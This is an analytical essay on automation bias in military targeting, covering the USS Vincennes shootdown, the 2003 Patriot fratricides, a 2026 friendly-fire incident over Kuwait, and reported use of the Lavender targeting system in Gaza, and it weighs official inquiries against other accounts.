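# Automation bias in military targeting: the USS Vincennes, the Patriot fratricides, Lavender and human control of weapons

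## What automation bias is, and the USS Vincennes shootdown of 1988

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of one's own checks and judgement. Psychologists did much of the early work on it in airline cockpits, where computers had taken over navigation and fault-finding from pilots. Armed forces use computers to detect, identify and rank possible targets, and they commonly keep a person in the process to catch the computer's mistakes. Automation bias can undermine this safeguard, which works only if the person checks the computer's output.

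Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, sort the resulting mistakes into two kinds. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not report it, such as when a pilot overlooks a slow loss of altitude because no alarm sounded. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output despite available contrary evidence, such as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because of a false fire warning while the other instruments read normal.

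An error counts as automation bias only if the person had access to contrary evidence. A pilot who follows a bad instruction with nothing to check it against is unlucky rather than biased. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, make this condition part of the concept and distinguish a weak form, in which people never consult the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they see it and follow the machine anyway. They would also exclude some errors that people make under an unreasonable workload.

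Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both kinds of error in an experiment published in 1999. Eighty students flew simulated flights on a desktop computer, keeping a symbol on a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The researchers told these students that the gauges and map were always accurate but the aid was not. The aid stayed silent on six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

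Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, and students without it missed 0.18. These figures come from Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA whose first study has the same design and results. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports the miss rates as 41% and 3%. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students obeyed it about 65% of the time, even though the correct reading was on the same screen. Only one student in the aided group never obeyed a wrong instruction, and almost a quarter obeyed all six.

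The aid still helped on balance because it was usually right. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for those without it. They also underrated it, guessing that it caught 81% of events when it caught 94%. People can evidently rely on a machine that they underrate, so telling them that it makes mistakes is a weak remedy. Professionals did no better in a related trial described in Aviation Today. Nearly every pilot shut down an engine in response to a false fire message, then wrote in a questionnaire that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin have since tested military cadets in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026).

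How much damage automation bias can do depends on the person's place in the process. Under in-the-loop control, a system cannot attack until a person approves. Under on-the-loop, or supervisory, control, it acts by itself unless a person stops it. Some weapons allow both. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper on autonomous weapons, lists the American air-defence systems Aegis and Patriot among those that can engage targets without a person firing each shot, under defined conditions.

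"Automation bias" has become a common label for military accidents that involve computers, and three questions help to test whether it fits. The first is whether the machine's output was wrong, because if it was right, the error lies somewhere else. The second is whether the operator could have checked the output with the time and displays available. The third is whether the operator deferred to the machine through a personal lapse or because the organisation had taught or ordered it. The third answer determines whether retraining one operator would change anything.

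### The morning of 3 July 1988

The USS Vincennes was a US Navy cruiser with the Aegis combat system, which links radar to computers that track ships and aircraft and control the ship's missiles. In the summer of 1988 it was patrolling the Persian Gulf, where Iran and Iraq were attacking merchant shipping in the eighth year of their war. The year before, an Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly hit an American frigate, the USS Stark. Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airport that civil and military aircraft shared, and American intelligence had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend.

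Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, which reconstructed the morning from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony. The Department of Defense released the report as *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988). The times below are Iranian local time, three and a half hours ahead of the Greenwich time in Fogarty's account, and the distances are in nautical miles.

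The shootdown followed a fight at sea. At about 07:00 the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery saw Iranian gunboats approaching a Pakistani merchant ship, and the Vincennes later sent its helicopter to watch them. At 09:45 the helicopter's crew reported that a boat had fired on them. Captain Will Rogers took the Vincennes towards the boats at high speed, asked for permission to engage, and opened fire at 10:13. According to *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a history by the director of the Navy's historical office, the chase had carried both American ships into Iranian waters, against standing orders, and the admiral who gave permission to fire did not know it. Censors cut this from the published inquiry.

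At 10:17, Iran Air 655, an Airbus on a regular short flight to Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas 27 minutes late. Its route passed over the gunfight. The Vincennes's radar picked it up at 47 miles, and an operator entered it as "unknown, assumed enemy". A sailor looked for the flight in the airline timetable but didn't find it. Cox attributes this to the dark room, a difference in time zones and the late departure.

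Between 10:19 and 10:20, the ship began to broadcast warnings. The identification supervisor then saw a transponder code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s and announced a possible F-14 over the internal voice circuit. Another operator labeled the aircraft "F-14" on the large display in front of the captain. In the same minute, a shell jammed in the forward gun. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other gun, and books and loose equipment fell from the consoles.

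At 10:21, the Vincennes told the task force commander, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, that it would fire on an F-14 at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. Less agreed, but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. One man in the room jumped up and called out that it might be a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised his hand to show that he had heard.

At 10:22, the aircraft came within 20 miles of the Vincennes. Rogers held his fire, partly because his ship had detected none of the radar signals a fighter might give off.

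Between 10:23 and 10:24, Rogers heard reports that the aircraft was descending and gaining speed, and he turned the firing key. Two missiles struck the Airbus eight miles away at 13,500 feet, killing all 290 people on board. Rogers had decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first heard of a possible threat.

The pilot had answered none of the warnings. Cox counts seven on the military distress frequency, three on the international one and none on air traffic control frequencies. Some of the military calls addressed an "Iranian F-14". The Vincennes's international calls gave a course and speed but no transponder code, which an airline pilot could have used to recognise his own aircraft. An American frigate sent the last international warning at 10:23 and included the code. Fogarty thought the crew, busy with the climb and with two sets of controllers, probably was not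 listening to the distress frequency.

### A climbing airliner and a descending fighter

The tapes from the Aegis computers leave no doubt about the flight. The Airbus climbed from take-off until the missiles hit it, stayed inside its air corridor, and sent one transponder code throughout, of the type that civil aircraft use. Several of the crew remembered something else. The Department of Defense timeline sets the recorded altitudes beside the recollections:

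| Distance from the ship | Altitude on the Aegis tapes | Altitude that a crew member recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 25 miles | 8,400 feet | 12,000 feet |
| 22 miles | 9,200 feet | 10,300 feet |
| 15 miles | 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
| 10 miles | 12,950 feet | 7,800 feet |

The first and last recollections come from the same man. He remembered the aircraft descending more than 4,000 feet during a period when it actually climbed more than 4,000.

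The F-14 label and the descent were separate errors, and both need explaining. Fogarty could account for the label. A ship identifies aircraft by sending a coded radio query, to which their transponders reply. Any aircraft can send a Mode III reply, but only military aircraft send Mode II replies. When the supervisor selected the Airbus on his console at take-off, his equipment began to query the area around it. That area did not follow the Airbus towards the ship unless he moved it by hand, and he left it in place for almost 90 seconds. A military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas probably sent the Mode II reply, and unusual atmospheric conditions carried its signal to the ship.

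The tactical information coordinator, the petty officer who passed on the air picture by voice, checked for that mistake by querying the aircraft again. He received only a Mode III reply but remained sure that it was an F-14.

The reports that the aircraft was descending are harder to explain. The same coordinator made them repeatedly from when it was about 15 miles away, and by the end he was shouting. General George Crist, who reviewed the inquiry as head of US Central Command, pointed out that the coordinator's console must have shown the altitude rising. The captain's chief adviser on air defence had the same figures on his console, but he passed the reports on to Rogers without looking at them. He testified that the data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". The large screens Rogers was watching could not show live altitude.

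One theory holds that somebody did read a true altitude from a console, for the wrong aircraft. Aegis gives each object it detects a numbered record, called a track, and the ships in a group exchange these records by radio link. Dotterway (1992), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, sets out the sequence as Rogers described it to her:

1. The Vincennes gave the Airbus track number 4474, while a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, entered the same aircraft in the link as 4131.
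2. The Aegis computer recognised the two tracks as one aircraft, kept 4131 and released 4474 for reuse. No signal told the operators.
3. Another American ship gave 4474 to a Navy A-6 attack jet more than 100 miles away, which was descending over the Gulf of Oman.
4. At about 10:22 Rogers asked what 4474 was doing. An operator typed in the number instead of selecting the symbol on the screen, and read out the figures for the A-6: fast and descending.

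Dotterway found some support for this in Fogarty's own timeline. At 10:22 an operator on the Vincennes called up track 4474 for five seconds. The aircraft shown was 110 miles away, on a different bearing, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots, so the number belonged to another aircraft by then. When she left that entry out, the remaining readings of altitude against distance fell almost exactly on a straight line.

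The official inquiry did not accept any such mix-up. Fogarty wrote that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, and concluded that no crossing of tracks had occurred. That finding does not rule out Rogers's account, which concerns the number 4474. But his account has gaps. A five-second look does not explain why the coordinator kept reporting a descent mile after mile, and anyone who read the whole entry would have seen a range of 110 miles. Fogarty also judged that the altitudes reaching the captain were correct until 15 miles, about a minute after the query. Cox presents the mix-up as fact, but the evidence better supports a later article from the Naval Postgraduate School, *The Vincennes Incident*, which offers it as one possible explanation.

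### Stress or software

Fogarty's own explanation was psychological. He had asked for two Navy medical specialists, who reached Bahrain after the hearings had closed. He drew on their opinion that the coordinator had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack he expected, which they called "scenario fulfilment". Much of the record is consistent with this. The coordinator had no doubt that the aircraft was an F-14, considered the officer in charge of his section weak, and used every gap on the voice circuit to remind his seniors of the threat. Everything else that morning also pointed towards an attack. But the theory would fit almost any misreading in the expected direction, and Fogarty accepted that the coordinator may simply have read the shrinking distance to the aircraft as its altitude, or called out distances that others took for altitudes.

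In *Machine Failing*, Jeffrey Ding attributes the failure to the way the Navy bought its software more than a decade before the shootdown. Scholars of military accidents usually argue either that accidents are unavoidable in complex systems so tightly connected that small faults spread quickly, or that well-trained organisations with the right culture can prevent them. Ding objects that both theories start their analysis when the system enters service. By then, he argues, a "waterfall" process has already fixed the design. In this process, officials write the requirements, contractors build to them, and users try the system only near the end, when changes cost too much. The result is confusing displays, undiscovered hazards and known faults that nobody repairs. He traces the same pattern in the Patriot system.

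His best evidence is that Aegis had no display showing whether an aircraft was rising or falling. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the main contractor, RCA, had urged his employers to include one in the mid-1970s, but he lost the argument. Operators on the Vincennes therefore had to compare successive altitude readings in their heads during a battle. Jaffe also recalled that the Navy reviewed the written requirements in a single meeting of a few hours. A report by government auditors, which drew on interviews from before the shootdown, also criticised the sea tests of Aegis because crews could work out roughly when and from where a mock attack would come.

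Jaffe was recalling events long afterwards, but Admiral William Crowe's August 1988 endorsement of the inquiry supports him. In it, Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended that the Navy look into showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens. The missing indicator cannot fully explain the error, though, because the readings on the coordinator's console rose from 11,000 feet to almost 13,000 while he reported a fall, and noticing that takes no arithmetic. Stress and expectation may explain why he believed the aircraft was descending, and the design of the displays may explain why nothing in front of his seniors contradicted him. Ding treats the display design as the deeper cause, since the Navy could have corrected it years in advance.

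### Does the label fit?

The Vincennes is a poor example of automation bias on the first of the three questions, though it is often cited as one. Aegis had the correct altitude and transponder code. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had used the computer as his only source of information. Kahn and colleagues (2024) therefore classify the case as bias against automation. The F-14 label is closer to automation bias in the usual sense, because the crew accepted a fleeting machine reading over better evidence from the same ship's computers. The track-number theory, if true, would add a second instance.

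The adviser could have checked the aircraft's altitude by glancing at his console. Checking was harder for Rogers, because he was directing a gun battle and his large screens didn't show altitude. Crist estimated that Rogers effectively had less than a minute to decide.

The deference was to colleagues, and the Navy defended it. Rogers had rearranged his team for the Gulf so that his most trusted air-defence officer sat beside him as adviser. A less experienced man took over that officer's old post, which in Crist's view removed a second check on the reports. The adviser also had to handle radio traffic with headquarters. Crist issued him a letter of censure for passing on information he had not verified. Crowe disagreed, arguing that nobody can double-check every report during battle, and the Secretary of Defense ordered the letter withdrawn.

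The clearest deference to a machine may have occurred on another ship, the Sides, which was about 18 miles from the Vincennes and tracking the same aircraft. Its captain, Commander David Carlson, saw the aircraft climb steadily and detected no signals from a fighter's radar. When he aimed his missile radar at it, which should have alarmed a military pilot, it did not react. According to Cox, Carlson concluded that it was an airliner but kept this to himself because he assumed that the Aegis radar was giving the Vincennes a better picture than his own.

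Carlson had contrary evidence but set it aside because he trusted the reputation of Aegis. He could not see the Aegis screen, which agreed with his evidence. Rank may have played a part too, since at 10:21 the Vincennes had received orders to take tactical control of his ship. The inquiry's timeline gives different reasons from Cox's, and trust in the Vincennes's radar is not among them. In the timeline, Carlson recalled judging the aircraft no threat because of how far from the Sides it would pass, what an F-14 could do against ships, the lack of radar signals, and precedent. He noted an altitude of 11,000 feet and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane in the west.

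## The Patriot fratricides of 2003 and John Hawley's analysis

The crew of the Vincennes got the aircraft's altitude wrong, although the ship's computers had it right. During the American-led invasion of Iraq fifteen years later, by contrast, the US Army's Patriot air and missile defence system was itself wrong, twice reporting incoming missiles that did not exist. Patriot missiles destroyed a British Tornado on 23 March 2003 and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three aircrew.

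*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives the fullest account of why the shootdowns happened. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s and led the Army's efforts to improve its operators' vigilance after the shootdowns. The Army had ignored his earlier warnings, which gives him a stake in how the shootdowns are explained, so his account needs checking against the official inquiries.

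### A mode built for nuclear war

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, several missile launchers and a control station for the crew. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. The computer classifies each object the radar detects as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or something else. In semi-automatic mode, the operator is "in the loop" and must authorise each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless the operator, now "on the loop", stops it. The operator can also abort a missile in flight.

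Hawley once asked an engineer at the main contractor where the logic of Patriot's automatic mode had come from. The engineer said it was adapted from Safeguard, an anti-missile system that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was designed to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, and once it had permission to start, its computer controlled the battle. Hawley thinks that was reasonable for Safeguard, because people would accept a high risk of error in a nuclear war.

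Patriot works much lower, in airspace it shares with friendly aircraft, where objects are far easier to confuse. Hawley called its logic "brittle" there, meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases. Operators had to handle those cases, but the automatic mode was nearly all-or-nothing and gave them few chances to influence an engagement.

The Army initially agreed. When it fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles. Ballistic missile intercepts happen too fast and are too complicated for a person to control each step, so crews switched to automatic mode. Stories circulated of near misses with friendly aircraft, but Patriot hit none. According to Hawley, the Army came out of the war overconfident and kept relying on automatic mode while cutting the training and experience of its crews.

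In 1992 Hawley wrote a working paper for the air defence community at Fort Bliss in Texas, applying existing research on people and automation to their work. He concluded that the Army would run into trouble if it kept using Patriot in automatic mode, but he could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training. By Hawley's account, a technical specialist from the Army's investigating team told him twelve years later that he had predicted everything that happened in Iraq. The paper was not published until 2005. Hawley himself claims only that specialists in his field can predict the kinds of error people will make with a machine, but not when or how often.

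### The Tornado

At 02:48 local time on 23 March, a Patriot missile struck a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator instantly. The aircraft had just begun its descent and was at about 17,900 feet. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the British board of inquiry, which shared evidence with the American investigators.

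The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, appeared on their screen, heading directly at them. They sent an identification query, received no answer, and fired in self-defence. They had about a minute to decide, and they complied with their rules of engagement.

Patriot classifies an object as a missile partly by how it flies and partly by its failure to answer the query. The programmed criteria had to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so they were very broad, and a Tornado descending towards its base matched them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

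The aircraft's failure to identify itself had a separate cause. Coalition aircraft could answer identification queries in an encrypted code, Mode 4, and an unencrypted one, Mode 1. Ground crew had checked the Tornado's Mode 4 before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure of a kind that might not show up in the cockpit. The battery could not use Mode 1 because its equipment lacked the codes. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor too, although a power failure might well have disabled both modes.

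The crew had little else to check the computer's classification against. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The board thought a better picture would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. Waiting would probably have worked as well, since the computer was likely to reclassify the Tornado as its path changed. But the Army trained its crews to fire early and trust the system, and gave them little practice in spotting false alarms.

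US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the war, blamed the failed transponder and found no negligence by the crew, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board, by contrast, listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot or how the Army was using it.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado barely fit the strict definition of automation bias, because the little evidence they had agreed with the computer and the evidence against it was on a network they could not access. The case also does not fit neatly with Hawley's emphasis on automatic mode. In the British account, the crew decided to engage and launched the missile themselves, so a rule requiring human approval would not have saved the Tornado.

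### The F/A-18

After losing the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any missile left its launcher. They kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready". Hawley describes how this arrangement failed on 2 April, as Lieutenant Nathan White was flying back from a mission over Iraq:

1. Electromagnetic interference led the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist.
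2. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare for a possible shot.
3. The batteries were still in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. The tactical director either did not know this or forgot it. The first available launcher fired.
4. The interceptor was a PAC-3, which destroys its target by hitting it and uses its own seeker on the final approach. There was no ballistic missile for the seeker to find, and it picked up White's aircraft instead.

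Ding's *Machine Failing* explains that when Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce a "ghost track", the false trajectory of a ballistic missile. This is a likely source of the interference. Hawley doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft.

The standby arrangement gave people a chance to look again, but it had a weakness: the order that ended that chance sounded like a preparatory step when it had the effect of a command to fire.

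CENTCOM's summary of its own inquiry gives a different account. According to the summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), a battery mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile and notified the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, another battery closer to the front also reported a missile. The matching reports made everyone more confident, and the centre ordered two missiles launched.

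The accounts may differ less than they seem to. An order to bring the launchers to ready was in effect an order to fire, and a short summary could easily record it as one. If radars following the same aircraft had jointly created the ghost track, agreement between the batteries could not confirm that the track was real, because both reports came from the same fault. Hawley's version also explains more, since the summary gives no reason why anyone mistook an aircraft for a much faster missile. But the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, reviewed Patriot's performance and cautioned that the data were often too limited to establish exact causes.

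An Army board of inquiry judged that the tactical director had enough evidence after the launch to abort the missile, and recommended that a general formally reprimand him for failing to do so. Hawley considered this an obvious case of hindsight bias, because the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army trained them to do. CENTCOM eventually announced that no disciplinary action was warranted.

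According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, CENTCOM's investigators found that soldiers had violated standard procedures for launching the missiles, which fits poorly with Hawley's defence. The public summary gave no details, so it is hard to tell whether somebody ignored his training or the training had drifted from the written procedures.

Patriot radars locked on to friendly aircraft often enough that pilots feared flying near them. UPI (2003) reported that White's last e-mail home had named American Patriots among his main concerns. On 25 March, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired a missile at the battery, causing no casualties. Ding notes that operational tests had also shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but that the Army had neither corrected the fault nor covered it in operator training.

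### Two errors in 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board called Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success. None of the nine caused damage or deaths.

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for every hostile missile. The panel estimated that, with some 60 batteries operating, a Patriot might have observed a friendly aircraft on millions of occasions. Even a very small chance of error each time was enough to produce a shootdown.

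The two shootdowns amount to about one in 20,000 sorties, but they were two of the 11 targets that Patriot engaged. An operator might reasonably believe that the system almost never mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile, but this does not mean that its alarms, which the operator has to judge, are almost always right.

The panel found that Mode 4 identification had "performed very poorly" and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it, since training exercises had exposed the problem. It also found that batteries could be isolated on the battlefield, because American air defence systems did not share and match their tracks as people assumed. It considered Patriot's largely automatic operation a poor match for Iraq. Crews had learned to trust the software, which suited a heavy missile attack but not airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. The panel wanted operators to have more control, which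 required changes to the software, displays and training.

### Hawley's diagnosis

In 2004 the commander at Fort Bliss, Major General Michael Vane, asked how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley in effect answered that nobody can do this reliably. People are bad at watching a machine for long periods when nothing unusual happens. They also lose track of the situation, so when an alarm comes they must first work out what is going on, whereas an operator who fires every missile personally knows the recent history of the battle.

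The Army had made this job harder. Before the war, it held that crews should trust Patriot without question. Training focused on certifying soldiers quickly to join a crew, and judged them on how well they performed fixed drills. The Army's own board criticised these "rote drills" for crowding out critical thinking. Hawley argues that such training makes crews brittle in the same way as the software, because both handle standard cases and fail on unusual ones. An operator who can only repeat the standard response adds no protection when the software fails in an unusual situation.

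For about two decades, American rules had required "positive human control" of systems like Patriot, much as later US policy on autonomous weapons does. But nobody clearly defined the phrase, and Hawley saw little sign that the requirement affected how the Army built or used its systems. Officials could claim to meet it with little more than a "warm body" at the console. In his view, a highly automated weapon is in practice fully automated if its crew is badly trained.

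Hawley proposed three remedies. Users should accept that the system makes mistakes and learn from experience when to trust it. Training should build real expertise through difficult cases. Developers should test designs with operators early enough to make changes.

Ding emphasizes the last of these most, in line with his theory that accidents begin in software procurement. He doubts that better crews would have made much difference in 2003, because the identification failures left them so little time and information. The Tornado case partly supports his view, since an expert crew would still have received no transponder signal and had no data link. But an expert might have known that descending aircraft could set off this alarm, and a short delay in firing would probably have prevented the shootdown.

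After 35 years of working with Patriot, Hawley wrote that he no longer knew what "adequately trained" meant for someone supervising a nearly autonomous weapon, and that it was unreasonable to expect anyone to supervise such a system reliably. If he is right, better training would reduce these accidents but would not make human supervision dependable.

### What the Army changed, and what it didn't

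Hawley thought the most important change was that the Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong. The Army added oversight to the decisions leading to a launch, included incidents like those of 2003 in its training, and taught operators how to query the system about its classifications.

By 2017, training had not become substantially longer, and soldiers still moved on before they became proficient. New lessons were mostly additions to the old courses. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of software upgrades, especially when events departed from the script.

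After White's death, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley objected that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for anyone to ask permission, so the order effectively took Patriot out of combat. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that needed intercepting. Similar restrictions were still in force when Hawley wrote.

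Hawley would keep automatic mode, because operators who insist on approving every shot will be overwhelmed when many ballistic missiles arrive at once. He treats this excessive caution as the opposite error to blind trust. Failing to intercept a missile can kill many people. In 1991 a software timing fault caused Patriot to miss a Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia.

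The hardest case is a battle in which many enemy missiles and friendly aircraft are in the same airspace, because operators must fire quickly enough to stop the missiles while taking care not to shoot down the aircraft. The Defense Science Board expected future wars to involve such battles.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

Kuwait faced such a battle on 2 March 2026, two days into the American and Israeli war against Iran. Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters during an attack by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members ejected safely.

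Kuwait operates Patriots, and suspicion fell on them at once. New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) recalled both shootdowns of 2003 and described a consensus that a Patriot was responsible. But three people familiar with the initial reports had already told the Wall Street Journal that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles and brought down all three aircraft.

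The physical evidence favours the explanation that a fighter shot down the F-15Es. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) noted that one F-15E had lost its tail fins and that every crew had survived, which suggests small air-to-air missiles fired from behind. Later footage, covered in TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026), fitted that explanation.

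CENTCOM opened an investigation but does not appear to have published its findings. In May, Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) stated as fact that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 was responsible. A month later Binnie (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*, still described the single-fighter account as uncorroborated. He also reported Iranian pilots' claim that their low-level raid had caused the confusion. In October the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) listed the losses simply as friendly fire, based on CENTCOM's March statement.

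If the press reports are right, the Kuwaiti incident has little in common with the Patriot cases. Pilots can misidentify aircraft without an automatic air-defence system. This apparently happened again on 4 December, when another American aircraft wrongly targeted an F-16, according to preliminary findings in CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026). Nothing published so far shows whether the Kuwaiti pilot acted on a faulty sensor reading, a controller's instruction or his own judgement.

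## Lavender in Gaza and AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 Iran war

The crews of the Vincennes and the Patriot batteries had minutes or less to judge an aircraft they thought was attacking them. Software that proposes targets for a bombing campaign is a decision-support system, which leaves the decision to a person. It usually allows more time because it can rank people or buildings well before a strike, and the officer who reviews its output is seldom in danger.

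On 3 April 2024 two Israeli publications, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language Local Call, reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) draws on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war and worked directly with AI-generated targets.

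### How scores became a list

The officers said that in earlier wars the army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. An officer first had to cross-check the evidence that a man was a senior militant, then find out where he lived and when he was home. After Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023, the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target, whatever his rank. That meant tens of thousands of people, and Israel had not routinely tracked the junior members.

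Lavender's task was to find them. By the officers' account, it worked like this:

1. The army trained the software on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, so that it learned which features they shared. A book by the commander of the intelligence unit 8200, which describes a similar machine, gives examples: belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, or changing phones every few months.
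2. The software looked for the same features in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant.
3. Officers chose a threshold, and everyone who scored above it became a potential target.

A senior officer, whom +972 calls B., said that when targets ran short, his colleagues lowered the threshold for attack, under constant pressure to produce more targets. The list reached 37,000 people at its peak. At times, a broader definition of "Hamas operative" added police officers and civil defence workers. A source who worked with the data science team said the training data also included employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not regard as militants. Training on their communications made the software more likely to give civilians high scores.

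The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, is one of two companion systems that dealt with places. It marks buildings that the army believes militants use. The military has talked about it openly, and OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported the military's claim that the Gospel helped find enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties. In an earlier +972 report that The Conversation quotes, a former intelligence officer called it "a mass assassination factory".

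A system called Where's Daddy? tracked people whom Lavender had marked. When they entered their family homes, it alerted a targeting officer, who then marked the house for bombing. The officers said the army preferred to attack people at home, usually at night with their families present, because the targets were easier to find there.

### Twenty seconds

About two weeks into the war, the army gave officers blanket permission to adopt Lavender's lists. Intelligence staff had checked a random sample of several hundred marked people by hand and found that Lavender had marked 90% of them correctly. From then on, the sources said, officers had to treat a mark much like an order. They did not have to ask why the software had chosen a person or look at the underlying intelligence.

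For junior suspects, the only remaining identity check was for an officer to confirm that the target was male, for instance by listening to his voice, because the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each person and checked dozens a day. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

At 20 seconds per person, reviewing 37,000 people takes about 206 hours of work, which ten officers could finish in less than 21 hours each. At ten minutes per person, it would take about 6,200 hours, or ten to eleven days for fifty officers on twelve-hour shifts. Reading the raw intelligence properly might take far longer than ten minutes, but reviews could have lasted much longer than 20 seconds and still been much faster than the old procedure.

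If 10% of the marks were wrong, the list contained about 3,700 people who were not militants. This figure is rough. The 10% was the share of marked people in the sample whom the checkers did not find to be affiliated with Hamas, and it did not measure how many militants Lavender missed or its accuracy across the whole population. If the sample had 300 people, sampling error alone would give a range of roughly 2,400 to 5,000 wrong marks. The result also depended on what the checkers counted as affiliation, and lowering the threshold for marking people would probably have raised the error rate.

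The figure of 3,700 is an estimate of people wrongly marked, not of people killed by mistake, because the army did not strike everyone on the list. Before a strike, it had to locate the person and judge the expected civilian deaths acceptable. Three sources said it used only unguided bombs on junior suspects, to save expensive ones, and one explained that this ruled out strikes on men who lived in high-rise buildings. B. said that the army "took out thousands of people" but gave no exact number. The estimate also leaves out the relatives and neighbours who died in strikes on correctly identified militants, and the cases in which a bomb hit a house after the target had left.

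Checking a target's sex could catch few of these errors. It worked when a militant had given his phone to his wife, but B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant passed his phone to a son, an older brother or another man, whose voice would then pass the check. The check also could not screen out male police officers, civil defence workers, or men who shared a militant's name and nickname. Even if half of the 3,700 had been women, some 1,850 men would have passed.

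### The military's reply

The Israeli military rejected the account. *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), published in The Guardian, describes Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources on members of armed groups, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. The military denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it met the legal definition.

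The military also said that commanders assessed the military advantage and expected civilian harm of each strike individually, and did not attack if the harm would be excessive. It said that the clear majority of its munitions were precision-guided, that unguided bombs were standard in developed armed forces, and that Hamas systematically placed its fighters and equipment among civilians. It "outright" rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

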